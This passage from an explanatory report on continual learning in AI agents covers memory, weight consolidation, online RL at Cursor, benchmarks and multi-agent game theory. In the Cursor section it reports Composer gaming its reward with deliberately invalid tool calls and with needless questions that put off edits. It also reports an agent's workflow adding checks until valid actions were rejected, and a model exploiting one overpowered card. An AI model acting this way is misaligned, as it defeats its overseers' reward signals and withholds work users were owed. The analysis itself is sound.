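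The paper's headline claim uses the first comparison, which mainly reflects a stronger base model. In the second, WebRL performed better than JitRL but cost about $9,900, against $200 for JitRL. In the last, GRPO nearly matched JitRL after 3,200 games, while JitRL needed only 50. Retrieval is therefore the better choice when an agent has little experience to learn from, but training can do better when data and money are plentiful.

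JitRL can choose only among actions that the model proposes or has tried before, so it can't add a skill the model lacks entirely. It also works less well when the situation is hard to describe in text, as with chess positions. Retrieval took 15 to 22 milliseconds with up to 500 stored steps and 47 milliseconds with 2,000 to 2,500 stored steps. At that rate, retrieval from a million stored steps would take about 14 seconds, although a better index could probably avoid this.

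### Correcting a wrong note

Stored experience can also mislead an agent for a long time. In another part of Anthropic's Pokémon experiment, Claude had to cross a cave called Mt. Moon from west to east. It had wrongly noted that a building at the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave.

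Anthropic then ran a process it calls dreaming, in which the model reviews its notes between sessions. The model compared its notes with a word-for-word log, found the error and corrected it. Qubit reports that the model then reached the city in just under 2,000 steps using the corrected note. This is a single case, and it depended on the log, because without it the model would have had nothing to check its notes against.

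Atlantico's *Les chercheurs soutiennent que les agents d'IA ont également besoin de « dormir »* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Ido Haber and Giulio Tononi, who want agents to set aside time to reorganise the notes, instructions and errors they accumulate. Both proposals work on the agent's persistent state, whereas Google's researchers have applied the comparison with sleep to the weights.

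### Memory blocks that change at different speeds

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has two kinds of memory. Its attention layers use whatever is in the current context, which disappears when the session ends. Its feed-forward layers hold what the model learned in training and normally don't change afterwards. Nested Learning, which Behrouz and Mirrokni announced for Google in November 2025 (*Introducing Nested Learning*), adds memories that change at intermediate speeds.

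It does this with a chain of feed-forward blocks called a continuum memory system. Block $\ell$ has weights $\theta^{(\ell)}$ and collects error signals over $C^{(\ell)}$ tokens before making one update:

$$\theta^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \theta^{(\ell)} - \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{last } C^{(\ell)} \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\, g\big(\theta^{(\ell)}; x_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is a token, $g$ is the error signal from it, such as a gradient, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* describes a version whose blocks update at four speeds, from once every 16 tokens to once every 16 million. In the coding agent, a fast block might keep track of the current job while a slow one learns the company's conventions.

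Google's test model, Hope, combines these blocks with a memory module that favours surprising information. The researchers trained versions with 340 million to 1.3 billion weights. The largest, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored about 58 on a set of standard tests, compared with about 57 for the best earlier design and 52 for a transformer. These tests measure general language ability, so they don't show how well Hope retains old skills while learning new ones.

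Different update speeds alone don't prevent forgetting. The full *Nested Learning* paper (2025) describes forgetting as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to discard some information to make room for more. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that passing knowledge to slower blocks only postpones the loss, so their sleep framework gives the model new weights to store that knowledge.

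### Consolidation and rehearsal during sleep

In the sleep framework, each block contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that selects among them. Just before a fast block's next update, the model stops taking in new data and consolidates what the block has learned:

1. The system calculates the fast block's update without applying it.
2. It adds a new low-rank expert, similar in form to a LoRA add-on, to the next slower block. It trains only this expert, so that the model with the update behaves like the model without it.
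3. It applies the update, turns on the new expert and clears the experts that the fast block received during earlier sleep periods.

Suppose the fast block has learned the build flag, but its next update would erase it. The updated model would then leave the flag out of its build commands. The new expert is trained to make the updated model match the old one, which still writes the flag. This training stores the flag in the slower block.

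The training maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})\big]$$

where $y$ is text that the updated model writes, $D$ is a divergence between the two models' predictions for that text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The reward $r$ is higher if the updated model continues a passage by the old model with a similar meaning and similar wording. This is close to the self-generated replay of Marek and colleagues, but here all the older weights stay fixed.

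Clearing the temporary experts frees space in the fast blocks, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its knowledge to. The researchers suggest including the spare weights from the start and leaving them inactive, so they presumably run out eventually.

The second stage is also called dreaming, but it changes the weights. The model reads a document and writes practice texts about it, while randomly chosen experts mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones. It trains a separate copy of the model on each text and gives a reward of 1 if the copy then does better on a test. The model learns to write texts that earn this reward. No human has to write the texts, but someone still has to supply the test.

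Behrouz and colleagues measured how well a model could answer questions about passages after learning them, without seeing the passages again. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Training directly on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method using self-written texts | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four memory speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |
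| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

The improvement over SEAL is only two or three points, so most of the gain over direct training comes from writing practice texts, which SEAL already did.

The best evidence about forgetting comes from a test with two languages new to the models, Manchu and Kalamang. Models that learned both from their prompts, one after the other, lost most of what they had gained. A version of Hope with three consolidation stages did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. The researchers also tested the framework without the new experts, but on mathematics problems, where removing them lowered the score by about one percentage point. That result is weak evidence on whether fresh weights prevent forgetting over a long series of tasks.

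The experiments used open models with about 1 to 8 billion weights. Search Engine Journal notes that Google's post of 27 October 2026 did not say how much computation a sleep cycle takes, and that no outside group had replicated the results. The new facts came from documents, not from conversations with users.

In a separate paper also titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues convert recent context into fast-changing weights before clearing it from the model's short-term store. They aim to handle long tasks without slowing each prediction. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) rehearses old conversations by mixing paraphrases with alternative answers and borderline cases.

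### Training the live model on its users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models on what users do with their output. Its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

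$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose 28%. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work, but they saw far fewer unwanted ones.

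Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It releases the new version only if it passes tests for lost abilities. The short cycle keeps the training data almost entirely on-policy.

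Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. With the trained model, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses took 10.3% less time. The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't report the underlying rates or how uncertain the differences are.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. First, it learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

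Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Tab has a similar incentive, since showing nothing earns 0 and a bad suggestion earns less. Cursor wants Tab to hold back when it is unsure, but an agent that holds back on every hard job is of little use.

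Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because users notice when they don't get what they want. That helps only if the reward reflects their dissatisfaction. In the second case it didn't, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits. Also, Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour, which is too soon to reveal a bad design decision.

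A small company could hardly copy this. Suppose half of the coding agent's edits stay in the code, and an update raises that by 2.28%, to about 51.1%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 30,000 edits with each version, by a standard rule of thumb. At 100 edits a day, the test would last more than a year and a half. The software is less of an obstacle, since RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same loop.

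### Choosing where a lesson should go

| | Stored experience | Scheduled consolidation | Live training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low to start, but every use needs retrieval | Unpublished for a sleep cycle | Large-scale training and many users |
| Delay before the lesson takes effect | Until the next task | Until the next sleep period | About two to five hours at Cursor |
| Undoing one lesson | Delete or edit the entry | Easy before consolidation, hard afterwards | Hard |
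| Readability | Text that people can check | Practice texts are readable, the weights are not | Feedback is readable, the weights are not |

After either kind of weight change, a developer can restore an earlier copy of the model, but this also discards everything else the model has learned since. Search Engine Journal points out that removing one false fact from the weights without other damage is still an unsolved research problem. Changing the weights also makes a model less predictable. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in an interview with the company that users trust today's models partly because their weights stay the same. A notes file can change an agent's behaviour too, but an engineer can compare today's file with yesterday's to see what changed.

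For the coding agent, the build flag belongs in a notes file, where someone can delete it when the company replaces the build tool. Once consolidation works reliably at larger scale, it would suit knowledge that the agent needs in almost every job and that rarely changes, such as the company's coding conventions. Live training is better for preferences that engineers show consistently in what they accept but would find hard to write down.

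## How well today's agents learn from experience, and how much that limits them

Suppose the company's coding agent fixes 84% of its bugs this month. That score could reflect what its model knew from the start, what it has since learned about the company's code, or an easy set of bugs. Even a rising score doesn't prove that the agent is learning, because the later bugs may be easier. To isolate learning, evaluators run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with everything it has kept from earlier tasks and once without it.

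### Measuring what experience adds

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two runs the gain:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{experienced}} - r_t^{\text{fresh}}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward on task $t$. Anything that makes the task easy or hard for that agent affects both terms, so the difference reflects only the accumulated experience. To compare agents that start from different levels, they divide the average gain by the room left for improvement:

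$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{experienced}} - \bar{r}^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{fresh}}}$$

Suppose one coding agent fixes 80% of bugs when starting fresh and 84% with experience, while a second goes from 40% to 64%. The first agent still fixes more bugs, but it has learned less. It gained 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 20%, while the second gained 24 of a possible 60, or 40%.

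### Six kinds of work with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, has six sequences of 12 to 120 connected tasks. They cover bug fixing, database questions, sales forecasting, poker, radio monitoring and predicting survival from a fictional disease. Each sequence contains a pattern, such as an opponent's betting habits, that no model could know from its training. Two or three experts in the field checked that each was realistic and learnable.

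In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure table names, with up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores 0. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6, did best, averaging 0.55 per question with experience and 0.21 without.

The database changes after question 20. For example, updated electronics prices appear in a new column but the old column stays, so a query that used to be right now returns a plausible but outdated number. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often formed wrong beliefs early and kept them despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

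Agents also made the opposite mistake. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. Its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. The agent then forecast sales of 321 for the next year, rising to 580 four years later.

Keeping notes sometimes made performance much worse. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand when it started fresh, but only 1.0 when it kept a notepad. An expert who knew the opponents' strategies would win about 9.5.

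The bug-fixing sequence is closest to the company's situation. It has 19 real bugs from two Python projects, and agents get a higher reward for fixing a bug in fewer steps, with a limit of 40. Sonnet 4.6 had an average reward of 0.37 without its history and 0.51 with its full history in the prompt. That gain is equivalent to about six fewer steps per bug, although part of it may come from fixing bugs that the agent without history failed to fix. Four of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it.

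### Keeping everything or choosing what to keep

Across the six sequences, the highest gain was 25.4% of the available room. Sonnet 4.6 achieved it with no memory system at all, just the whole history in its prompt. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The fairest test of this compares systems built on the same model, GPT-5.4. A reward of 0 means doing as well as plain GPT-5.4 from a fresh start, and 100 is the maximum:

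| What the system keeps | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0: short memories, with the ten most relevant retrieved | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
| Codex: a history that it condenses as it grows | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| ACE: a playbook that it updates after each task | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad: notes that the model rewrites | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 |

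Full history clearly beat the playbook and the notepad. Mem0 gained as much as full history, but partly because it started lower, doing worse than plain GPT-5.4 from a fresh start. A memory system can thus increase its gain by lowering the model's initial performance, which is a good reason to report reward as well.

The best method also depended on the task. In radio monitoring, the agent must remember every channel it has detected, including those that have gone silent, and it gained almost twice as much from full history as from Mem0. In database work, a few reusable facts help answer many questions, and the agent gained about 50% more from Mem0 than from full history.

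These sequences are short enough that keeping the full history is practical, but a coding agent's history would soon outgrow its context window, so it would have to select or condense its memories. The margins of error on gain are also too narrow, because the researchers ran each fresh-start baseline only once.

In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original 12 systems. Its figures differ slightly from the paper's. The best gain is 24.1%, and Mem0 leads full history on GPT-5.4, 22.4% to 18.9%. The results therefore cover only models from early 2026, and the evidence against memory systems is weaker than the paper suggests.

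### Ladders of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests newer models on longer assignments. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, is a ladder of five levels, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. In one ladder, the agent maintains a processor design. It lists the bug fixes that the company's old version lacks, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, patch the design, review its security and write notices for customers. The models' weights stay frozen, but agents may carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next.

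The team ran 17 combinations of model and harness twice. In the first trial, agents had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed learned which category of requirement it had missed and could try once more. The share of levels passed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points in the second trial. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code came first, passing 42.2% of levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second, and it completed 23.3% of the ladders in the second trial. Claude Sonnet 5 improved more, from 27.0% to 40.2% of levels.

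The difference between the trials combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt. An agent that passed any level half the time by luck would pass 19% of all levels with one attempt per level and 46% with two, without learning anything. The real improvement was much smaller, which suggests that agents mostly kept failing for the same reasons, which a hint about the category didn't fix.

Progress up the ladder is just as hard to interpret. In the first trial, the median agent passed level two in 50% of the ladders where it had passed level one, and level five in 75% of those where it had passed level four. This increase may not be due to learning, because the ladders that an agent finds hard drop out before the later levels.

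A pass also requires every item on a checklist, and the average checklist has about 27. An agent that gets each item right with probability 0.97 would pass only about 44% of levels with 27 items, so the scores partly measure thoroughness. Grading errors also accumulate across items. The automatic grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual items. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every item, it would wrongly fail more than half of all perfect submissions. Real errors probably cluster in a few ambiguous items, so the true rate of wrongful fails should be lower.

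The team acknowledges that measuring what agents carry between ladders would take another comparison, in which each agent loses its notes before every task. Without that comparison, which would provide the gain measure, the exam shows that agents struggle with long chains of connected work, but not how much of the difficulty comes from poor learning.

The harness clearly affects performance. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second trial with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with another called OpenClaw. But harnesses differ in more than memory, so this gap doesn't measure learning either.

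### A board game that models began to learn

The clearest evidence of change over time comes from *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Models play the opening of an obscure card-based board game ten times, with up to 21 objectives to achieve in each game. They can keep notes, and the harness condenses older text when it grows too long. Only the better of the last two games counts. To measure learning, Epoch subtracts from this score what the same model scores when it plays only two games, without practice.

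In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence that agents learned. That month, an outside audit commissioned by Epoch found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined, saying that keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure.

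By October, agents were improving with practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch observed that more capable models took better notes. The size of these gains remains uncertain because technical settings can affect scores as much as practice does. Changing how long text could get before the harness condensed it had earlier moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives.

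High scores alone would have been misleading. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Agents can look up the text of any card, so it's unclear from the perfect scores whether Astra discovered the trick by playing or by reading. Epoch has since banned the card because it lets players skip much of the planning the test is meant to measure.

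### Losing skills without changing the weights

An agent with frozen weights can still get worse at old tasks if it rewrites its own instructions or deletes its notes. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such losses in four things an agent can change: its workflow, skill files, weights and memories.

The largest effect was in workflows, the fixed sequences of prompts and checks that guide an agent through a job. The researchers started with a workflow that suited simple customer-service requests and had a language model revise it after each round of failures on complex ones. The revisions kept adding checks, until the workflow began to reject valid actions because they looked slightly unusual. The coding agent could have the same problem if it added a check after every rejected patch.

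In a protected version, the model revising the workflow also received a summary of what had made the original succeed. With GPT-5.1 as the reviser, the final protected workflow succeeded on 52.8% of simple requests, compared with 41.8% for the unprotected one. These figures compare only the final workflows, so they don't measure how much either lost during revision. The protected workflow also did better on complex requests, with 33.4% success compared with 23.9%. The unprotected workflow therefore hadn't lost old skills in exchange for new ones, and much of its trouble probably came from bad revisions.

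The other effects were small. One agent kept a skill library of limited size and deleted its least-used entries to make room. As its work moved from algebra to geometry and then number theory, its algebra got worse. Merging similar skills and protecting useful ones improved final scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points. When the weights changed, a penalty like EWC's helped by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Protecting memories reduced the average loss on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

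### How much the gap matters

In June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for general AI and said nobody would solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports these views and two others. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, by contrast, want a different design.

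The benchmarks support Patel's description of the weakness. The best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved only a quarter of the available improvement, and experience often made agents worse. It's less clear that the weakness holds back AI as a whole. Models whose weights don't change during use have kept getting better from one release to the next. According to Epoch AI, leading models could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire a few months ago, but now win over 90% of games on its easiest setting and up to 20% on its hardest.

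But that progress comes from developers training new models, and a new model has no more information about the company's payroll script than the old one had. Fixed weights are therefore only a small handicap in work that depends on general skill. They matter more when the work depends on facts found only in one workplace, as much ordinary office work does, and Patel's argument is strongest for those jobs.

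The Earthborne Rangers results make Amodei's claim more plausible, since learning scores there rose from about zero to between two and five objectives in three months. Douglas's prediction has much less support. The only one of the three benchmarks that measures gain across several kinds of work has no results for the newest models, and no published score comes close to a solution. But no system tested on these benchmarks updates its weights, so a company could have better methods than these results show.

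The evidence for Lambert's expectation is mixed. Better models learned more on Earthborne Rangers without any new learning mechanism. On Continual Learning Bench, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% with full history, while the smaller and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 likewise gained less than Sonnet 4.6.

Nobody has entered a system with a different design in these benchmarks, so the case for one remains untested. The recent improvement at least shows that current models hadn't reached the limit of what they can learn from notes. Patel seems to have been right that agents learn poorly from their own work. He was probably too pessimistic about how soon that would begin to change, though the evidence for this comes mainly from a single board game.

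### If copies pooled what they learned

Thousands of copies of one model can work at the same time, and in principle each could learn from what all the others have seen. Transformer notes that deploying a continually learning model at scale could greatly speed up changes in the labour market.

Pooling would help most with rare lessons. If a lesson comes up in a fraction $q$ of jobs, the chance that an agent has met it after $n$ jobs is

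$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose a certain build failure occurs once in 5,000 jobs. After 100 jobs, a single coding agent has a 2% chance of having seen it. If a thousand copies each do 100 jobs, at least one will almost certainly see it. If the failure occurred once in 10 jobs, each copy would almost certainly see it on its own. A thousand copies therefore don't learn a thousand times as much as one. But if they share what they learn, every copy could soon have experience that would take a human engineer decades to collect.

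Cursor already pools experience in a limited way by training its models on the reactions of all its users. Such training might also reduce forgetting. A single agent may work only in Python for three months, but a thousand copies at different companies produce a mixture of Python, Java and database work every day. Training on that mixture has much the same effect as replay.

Sharing lessons between companies would be harder. A build flag that one company needs may break another's builds, and a note about a client's code may be confidential. A wrong note would also mislead every copy instead of one. The shared store would soon be far too large for any model's prompt, so each copy would have to find the few lessons that apply to its current job. Today's agents often fail to do this even with their own notes. In the survival-prediction tasks, one agent had recorded the relevant variables from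 earlier studies, but it decided that the patient groups those variables described belonged to some other study and gave all 28 groups the same estimate.

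## Why learning among other learners may never settle

Two learning agents can each keep improving against the other's current behaviour without ever settling on stable policies. Suppose the coding agent can write a careful patch or a quick one, and the reviewing agent can read it closely or skim it. A careful patch always earns the coding agent a reward of 1. A quick patch earns it 2 if the reviewer skims and 0 if the reviewer reads closely. The reviewing agent earns 1 for closely reading a quick patch or skimming a careful one, and 0 otherwise.

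While the reviewer skims, the coding agent learns to write quick patches. The reviewer then learns to read closely, so the coding agent learns to write carefully. Once every patch is carefully written, the reviewer learns to skim again, and the cycle repeats.

### Stochastic games and Nash equilibrium

The standard model of several agents in one environment is the stochastic game. In each state $s$, every agent $i$ chooses an action $a^i$. The joint action $\mathbf{a}$ determines each agent's reward $r^i(s, \mathbf{a})$ and the probability $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ of moving to state $s'$. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected total reward $J^i$, which depends on every agent's policy. A stochastic game with only one agent is the ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If there is only one state and later rewards have no weight, the game reduces to a matrix game like the one about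 patches, as *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) notes.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. For every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$,

$$J^i(\pi_*^i, \pi_*^{-i}) \ge J^i(\pi^i, \pi_*^{-i})$$

where $\pi_*^{-i}$ stands for the equilibrium policies of all the other agents. In the patch game, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one of the two agents would always rather switch. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. If the reviewer skims half the time, quick and careful patches both earn the coding agent 1 on average. If half the patches are careful, reading and skimming both earn the reviewer 0.5. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that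 players may randomise.

For any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment, so the environment changes as they learn. The agent's own learning contributes to this change, because the others train on data that includes its actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that developers commonly justify single-agent algorithms by treating the other agents as part of the environment. That justification holds if the other agents are frozen, but not while every agent is learning.

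### Gradient steps that lead away from equilibrium

In an even simpler game, one player chooses a number $x$ and wants to raise the product $xy$. The other chooses $y$ and wants to lower it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where neither player can change the product alone. Both players take gradient steps of 0.1 at the same time:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1x$$

From (1, 0) they move to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, −0.2). The squared distance from the equilibrium after a step is

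$$(x + 0.1y)^2 + (y - 0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, wherever the players are. After 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far away as when they began, and they have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times. Neither player has made a mistake by its own lights, since each step improves its result against the other's current choice.

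Smaller steps only slow the process down. With steps of 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to travel about as far, and the distance grows by about 5%. With infinitely small steps, they would circle forever at a constant distance.

The patch game behaves the same way. Let $x$ be the probability of a careful patch minus 0.5, and $y$ the probability of skimming minus 0.5. The gradient is $-2y$ for the coding agent and $2x$ for the reviewer. With a learning rate of 0.05, the distance from $(0, 0)$ again grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ per step, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

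This can be fixed if the players look ahead. In the extragradient method, each player calculates where both would be after an ordinary step, then takes its real step using the gradient at that point:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1(y - 0.1x), \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1(x + 0.1y)$$

Now each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{0.9901}$, and after 100 steps the players are at 0.61 times their original distance. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, list this method among several that provably converge in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The method is easy to apply when one developer trains both players, but harder for a company whose reviewing agent belongs to a vendor with its own training schedule.

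### What no learning rule can guarantee

A better learning rule can thus lead players to equilibrium in a game where another rule fails. Whether any rule could do so in every game depends on what the players know and on how strictly one defines convergence.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied "uncoupled" learning rules, in which each player adjusts its policy using everyone's current policies and its own payoffs, but not the other players' payoffs. Most practical training is uncoupled, because each agent learns from its own reward. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule always reaches a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. Their proof doesn't assume that the players are rational or trying to improve.

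One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two options, who all want to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each option with probability 0.5. Player 1's equilibrium probability has to keep player 3 indifferent between the two options, so it depends on player 3's payoffs. A small change in those payoffs moves player 1's probability to, say, 0.51 and leaves the other two players' at 0.5.

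A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave player 1 at 0.51 in the changed game. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at 0.51 in the original game. The rule therefore doesn't move player 1 back towards 0.5 while the others are at 0.5, and the same argument applies to the other two players. This means that the matrix describing how small displacements evolve has only zeros on its diagonal. A matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero. Their real parts are the rates at which displacements grow or shrink, and these can't all be negative, as a stable equilibrium requires, if they sum to zero.

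The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the current policies. Hart and Mas-Colell name several exceptions. Uncoupled rules do converge in two-player zero-sum games, where a player that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Other uncoupled rules reach a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Their later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who sometimes move at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium without randomised choices, if one exists. The procedure is a form of search, so the result is less reassuring for agents with many possible policies.

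*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that for at least one game, no learning rule meets two conditions, even if the players know everything about the game. The first is that the rule leaves every equilibrium where it is. The second is that some continuous measure of progress falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and is constant across any connected set of equilibria.

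The example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every path ran downhill to the loop, a thin region around the loop would need to have the same basic shape as the space of all policies. But the region has a hole and the space does not, so some paths don't run downhill to the loop. Similarly, you can't pull a filled disc onto its rim without tearing it.

The impossibility theorem relies on games with a continuous set of equilibria, which arise only by rare coincidence. Most games have separate equilibria, and for those Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. This is hardly learning, because someone has to find the equilibrium first. The paper also extends the theorem to approximate equilibria in a less exceptional set of games, under the stronger assumption that players at any approximate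 equilibrium stay there. The theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance. Players who jump to random policies will eventually land near an equilibrium, although this can take exponentially long.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium in advance is hard even with two players. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is complete for the class PPAD, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class. Every PPAD problem has a solution, but it can be hard to find. In the standard example, a huge network is made up of one-way paths, and the start of one path is known. That path must end somewhere, but following it to the end may take exponentially many steps. Researchers generally doubt that PPAD problems have fast algorithms, but nobody has proved this.

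In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue that the main obstacle to learning is computational difficulty, not the shape of the space. They describe two families of rules that converge in every game with separate equilibria, and show that a fast way to compute a single step of either would have consequences that most researchers consider unlikely. For the simpler family, it would make every PPAD problem easy to solve. They conjecture that the same is true of any rule that always converges. The conjecture is still open, and they give reasons why the usual methods of proof probably can't settle it. A rule whose steps are fast to compute could still need exponentially many of them, so the known difficulty of finding equilibria doesn't directly rule out a rule that has such steps and always converges.

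Finding a coarse correlated equilibrium, a relaxation of the problem, becomes harder when a game has states. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal recommends actions, and no agent would gain by committing in advance to ignore it. In matrix games, the average play of simple learning rules approaches these equilibria. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that they are PPAD-hard to find in two-player stochastic games if policies may depend only on the current state. The proof uses games in which the players take turns, so a shared signal can't help them. It left open whether equilibria might be easy to find in simpler games. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that finding them is just as hard when only one player controls the transitions and each player has two actions.

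All of this difficulty can arise even when the agents' interests don't conflict. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies teams that share one reward but whose members see different things and must act on their own observations. It assumes that the plan covers fewer steps than there are states. Under that assumption, planning for one agent that sees the whole state can be done in polynomial time. Planning for two agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete, and NEXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

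An agent planning alone can summarise what it has seen as a probability for each state. An agent in a team also has to consider what its teammate has seen and will therefore do. Suppose each agent makes one of two observations per step and has two actions. Over five steps, it may have to act after any of 31 histories, so it has $2^{31}$, or about 2 billion, policies. A team of two has about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of policies.

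The hardness proof translates a puzzle about tiling an enormous board into a task for two agents. Each agent receives one square and must name the tile that belongs there. To be sure their answers are compatible, the agents must agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board, which is hard to find.

These worst-case results mean that no general algorithm can solve every problem of this kind with a reasonable amount of computation. They don't show that the particular problem facing the coding agent and its reviewer is intractable.

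### Choosing between equilibria

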